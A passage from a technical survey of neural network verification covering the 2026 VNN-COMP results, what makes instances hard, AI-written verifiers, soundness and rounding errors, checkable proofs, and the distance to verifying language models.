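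The encoding stays small because G and H share their variables. A network with five layers of 50 neurons needs 250 variables and 500 constraints, compared with 450 and 700 if G and H are written separately. Each round is still a mixed-integer program if the plan includes integer decisions, but the network adds no binary variables.

Sreekumar and colleagues tested DCEmbed against exact encodings on two kinds of planning problem with integer decisions. On the largest resource allocation problem, DCEmbed's average distance from the best solution over the run was less than a quarter of the best exact method's. In a planning problem with uncertain outcomes, DCEmbed reached the surrogate's global optimum about five times faster than Gurobi ML, Gurobi's package for embedding trained models. Exact mixed-integer formulations were still 4.81% from the optimum at the time limit.

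DCEmbed could not have proved that solution optimal by itself, because it computes no lower bound. Sreekumar and colleagues point out that α,β-CROWN can also do global optimization over continuous inputs. But α,β-CROWN must then also propagate bounds through the planning problem's own objective and constraints, whereas DCEmbed leaves them to a standard solver.

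## How large a network can be verified today

Results from different verification papers are hard to compare because the networks and machines differ from paper to paper. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition, runs every tool on the same problems and on machines of equal cost. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, up from seven in 2025.

### The 2026 competition

A competition instance consists of one network, one property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report 3,373 instances in the 24 benchmarks of the regular track and 245 in the six benchmarks of the extended track. In the regular track, the average time limit ranges from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the benchmark.

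Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines. Two have a GPU, and the third has more processor cores instead. The eight highest-ranked tools all ran on the same machine, which has one GPU with 24 GB of memory. The results therefore show what verifiers can do in minutes on modest hardware.

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an undecided instance scores zero. Speed within the time limit doesn't affect the score. The best tool on each benchmark then gets 100, and the other tools' scores are scaled in proportion, so a benchmark with 18 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. The highest possible total in the regular track is 2,400.

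| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Properties proven | Counterexamples found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple, which came ninth, is a deliberately basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen entered for comparison. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither proves the property. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so branch and bound matters mainly for the proofs.

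α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, solved 94% of the instances. This figure depends heavily on one benchmark, SafeNLP, which has nearly a third of all instances and networks with only about 4,000 parameters. On the other 23 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved 91%. Its developers also proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, and teams can choose their tool's settings for each one.

Most of the remaining difficulty is in image classification. Five benchmarks with image classifiers account for 190 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to solve.

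### Why parameter count is a poor guide

The next table sorts eight of the benchmarks by the size of their largest network.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN solved | Vibecheck solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 158 |
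| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 178 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 |
| SAT ReLU (logic formulas) | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the largest vision transformer in the table, but α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGG16 instances and only 62% of the transformer instances. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties of the smallest network, which has 275 parameters, while four tools proved at least 15 of the 18 properties for VGG16.

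These percentages also depend on how the proposers selected the instances. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, they removed images that plain CROWN or a similar method could already verify, so the success rate on a random sample would be different. The time limits differ too, averaging 20 minutes for VGG16 and 100 seconds for the other three image benchmarks.

### What makes an instance hard

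The number of neurons is also misleading, because a verifier only has to branch on the unstable ones, as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes. How many are unstable depends on the allowed inputs as well as the network.

The VGG16 properties range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The network's first layer applies 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, so changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons. The change spreads to more neurons in later layers, but most of the network can still be stable. Solving these 18 instances therefore doesn't mean that a verifier could handle a much larger change to the whole image.

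Another benchmark, MetaRoom, has image classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 instances. The verifier must determine whether the classifier still recognizes an object when the camera moves, but some of the movements are only a hundredth of a millimeter.

ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes instances harder without changing what the network computes. It rewrites the network so that some stable neurons become unstable. A simple identity shows how this is possible. For any numbers y and t,

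y = t + ReLU(y − t) − ReLU(t − y).

If a neuron is always on and t lies between its bounds, the right-hand side computes the neuron's output y with two unstable neurons. Suppose y lies between 1 and 3, and t is 2. When y is 2, the triangle relaxations of the two new neurons allow any output from 1.5 to 2.5. The rewritten network has only one more neuron, but its relaxation is looser and the solver may now have to branch.

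The ReluSplitter benchmark has 120 instances taken from older benchmarks such as ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, NeuralSAT solved 108, PyRAT 94 and SuperSimple 52. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks, so these totals don't measure how much harder the rewriting made verification.

Networks with few inputs are usually easier to verify, because the verifier can split the input box instead of the neurons. The two-level lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero, but only two inputs, and five tools solved every instance. In another benchmark, one network generates a road image from five inputs and a second network estimates the distance to the car in the image. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 instances.

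The LSNC-ReLU network has only six inputs but is still hard to verify. The property concerns whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable, and it must hold over a whole region of states instead of a small box around one state.

The type of network matters too. A mixed-integer linear program can represent a ReLU network exactly, but not a vision transformer, which multiplies intermediate values by each other and applies a softmax. The transformers in the competition have two or three layers, and their designers replaced the standard layer normalization with a simpler component. They classify 60% to 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the verifier only has to consider changes of up to 1/255 in each input value.

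Traffic-sign recognition networks, whose weights or activations are restricted to −1 and 1, were even harder to verify. No tool proved any property for them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and the other nine remain undecided.

Verification is NP-hard, but some instances are easy in practice. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as networks, much as Katz and colleagues did to prove NP-hardness. Four tools solved all 100 instances. Random formulas of this size are usually easy for modern SAT solvers. The benchmark is mainly meant to test whether verifiers give correct answers.

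### Networks trained to be verified

Training a network for provable robustness makes verification easier, but some checks still time out. Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with a recent method of this kind and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. Running just those checks one after another takes about 35 days.

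| Images | Allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Proven robust | Timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

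For CIFAR-10 with a change of 2/255, we cannot tell which network is more robust because of the timeouts. The wide network has a lower proven share than the standard one, 60.3% compared with 66.0%. But if every image that timed out is robust, the true shares are 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one. A researcher who compares training methods by their proven shares could therefore pick the worse network.

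Increasing the allowed change from 2/255 to 8/255 reduced the number of timeouts by a factor of 5 to 11, even though a larger change normally makes more neurons unstable. Each network was trained for its own allowed change, and training for the larger one probably left more neurons stable. However, accuracy fell by more than 26 percentage points.

Kaulen turned 60 of these checks into a competition benchmark, including 18 that had timed out. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck solved 33. SuperSimple solved 11, all by finding counterexamples.

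### Solvers written by AI

Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed it in only two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck solved 98% as many instances as α,β-CROWN and gave no wrong answers in the regular track.

Most of Vibecheck's techniques were already known. It combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN-style slope tuning with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers call "maybe new". Its ranking therefore mainly shows that an AI agent can quickly turn published ideas into a verifier close to the best available. nnenum, an older CPU-based verifier from the same group, solved 1,378 instances and came eleventh.

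AI agents can also solve individual mixed-integer programs that generic solvers could not. MIPLIB is a public collection of mixed-integer programs, and a problem in it counts as open if nobody has proven which solution is best. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) selected ten open problems and gave each to a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with a prompt to find the best possible upper and lower bounds by designing specialized algorithms. The agents combined heuristics, tree searches and mathematical arguments with calls to open-source linear programming solvers.

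Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) gives the results of five early tests:

| Problem | Time (minutes) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bppc6-06 | 20 | Proved optimality |
| bab3 | 34 | Proved optimality |
| assign1-10-4 | 11 | Proved optimality |
| momentum3 | 150 | Improved both bounds |
| comp12-2idx | 150 | No improvement |

In 2019, Gurobi had found the best known solution to bppc6-06, a packing problem, after about 11 hours on 48 threads, but nobody had proved it optimal. The second problem, bab3, is much larger, with 393,800 variables and 23,069 constraints.

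AutoMIP, the research agent in *Autoresearch in Mixed-Integer Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (2026), found new best solutions for 31 of 60 open MIPLIB problems. In a minimization problem, a new best solution lowers the upper bound but doesn't prove optimality.

Rybin's agents exploited the structure of each problem, as specialized verifiers do with networks. An agent could probably do the same for an important verification problem that existing tools can't solve, but it would be too slow for routine use. At Rybin's average of 30 minutes per problem, one agent would need more than three years to run Kaulen's 60,000 checks. For large sets of similar problems, it makes more sense to have an agent write one reusable solver, as Wehbe and Bak did.

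In Rybin's own test with a neural network, the agent had to find bounds on the lowest possible training loss of an image classifier with 4.6 million parameters. This differs from verification because the agent was choosing the weights, while a verifier takes the weights as given and searches over the inputs.

### Wrong answers

Verifiers contain bugs, so their proofs can be wrong. The competition recorded 1,135 wrong answers or missing counterexamples in the regular track, 955 of them from Agate, an early prototype. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted the tool's counterexamples.

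NeuralSAT made 94 mistakes, most of them on SafeNLP. They lowered its score by about 140 points and moved it from third place to fourth. α,β-CROWN made one mistake, on SoundnessBench. It solved 59 of the 60 instances there but scored lower than Vibecheck, which solved 53 and made no mistakes.

False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, because the organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation has to provide a valid counterexample, or the proof is accepted. A false proof can therefore earn full points if nobody finds a counterexample.

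On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and no other tool more than 111. The benchmark's proposers removed most images with known counterexamples, so they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks. It may have a much better method for transformers, but this result is weak evidence of that until someone checks the proofs.

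A tool can get a perfect score without proving anything. SobolBox runs the network on many inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. SobolBox was right on all 32 instances for the lattice networks but gave two wrong answers on the image-generating networks.

SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench are designed to catch errors of this kind. SAT ReLU uses formulas generated with known answers, and SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that gradient-descent attacks have trouble finding. Passing either benchmark does not prove that a verifier is correct on other networks.

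### Rounding errors

Verifiers can also be wrong because of rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Rounding errors in verification are usually much smaller, but a proof can depend on whether a lower bound is slightly above or below zero. A verifier can guard against these errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but this takes extra time and loosens the bounds.

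The deployed network also rounds, so its outputs differ slightly from those of the ideal network, which uses exact arithmetic. A verifier normally proves a property of the ideal network. If the margin is very small, that property may not hold for the deployed network, even if the proof is correct.

The competition's rules handle this only partly. A counterexample whose output is only within the 0.0001 tolerance earns full points, but it doesn't count against a tool that proved the property. In an extended-track benchmark on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and Vibecheck found counterexamples to 17. The benchmark has only 50 instances, so at least one property counts as both proven and violated, probably because of the tolerance.

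PyRAT guards against its own rounding errors when it runs on a CPU. Kaulen and colleagues list a CPU-only machine for PyRAT in 2025, but it ran on a machine with a GPU in 2026, so some of its latest results may lack this protection.

### Proofs that another program can check

Katz and colleagues had already suggested two remedies in 2017: replaying a solver's floating-point results in precise arithmetic, and producing proofs that a separate program can check. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier because it doesn't have to search.

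For example, to prove that f ≥ 1 for the two-neuron network, where f = 3 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), a verifier can list the three leaves of its search tree with one line of arithmetic for each:

| Leaf | Why f is at least 1 |
| --- | --- |
| First neuron off | f ≥ 2 − (x1 − x2)/2 = 1 + (1 − x1)/2 + (1 + x2)/2 |
| First on, second off | f = 3 − x1 − x2 = 1 + (1 − x1) + (1 − x2) |
| Both on | f = 3 − 2·x1 = 1 + 2(1 − x1) |

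Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so none of the terms in parentheses is negative. The checker has to confirm that the equations are correct, that the three leaves cover every case, and that the triangle inequality in the first leaf and the neuron bounds it depends on are valid. All the numbers are fractions, so the checker can do this without rounding. The factors in front of the parentheses are the multipliers that a linear programming solver or β-CROWN would find.

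The length of such a proof grows with the search tree. For the quadrotor controller in the clipping experiments, the proof would need an entry for every leaf in a search of 1.1 billion subproblems. Clipping and cutting planes reduce the number of leaves, but they also add steps that the checker must be able to verify.

The competition doesn't yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal. This requirement would settle cases like ACT's transformer results, because the organizers could check the proofs instead of waiting for a counterexample.

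### The distance to large language models

The language benchmark in the competition, SafeNLP, covers only a small part of a language system. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers. A classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons then decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. To create an instance, the proposers generate many rewordings of a sentence and find the smallest box that contains the resulting points. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box.

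α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 662. But Sentence-BERT itself is not part of the verified network. A new rewording can fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification to complete but still small language models, including BERT-tiny, a classifier with two layers and 4.4 million parameters. The method follows the word embeddings through to the model's final answer.

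The paper extends the method to GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The goal is to certify that the model's most likely next token, a word or part of a word, stays the same when its input changes slightly. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and analyzing each one in detail would take too long. The method therefore analyzes only the 20 most likely tokens in detail and uses a looser bound for the rest. In one test, 25 of 50 samples passed the detailed check but could not be certified because of the looser bound.

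Ladner and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper on ZonoGPT, which NeuralSAT's developers present as a step toward verifying large GPT models.

A result for one token is far from a guarantee about a conversation. To show that a 100-token answer stays the same, a verifier would have to certify 100 predictions. The result would also cover only inputs close to the original, but two sentences with the same meaning can have very different representations. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest models since have over a thousand times as many parameters.

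Parameter count is again only part of the difficulty. α,β-CROWN leaves 38% of the competition's selected instances undecided for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Before a verifier can start, someone also has to express the property as a condition on the model's inputs and outputs. This is straightforward for "the most likely token stays the same", but nobody knows how to do it for "the model never gives dangerous medical advice".
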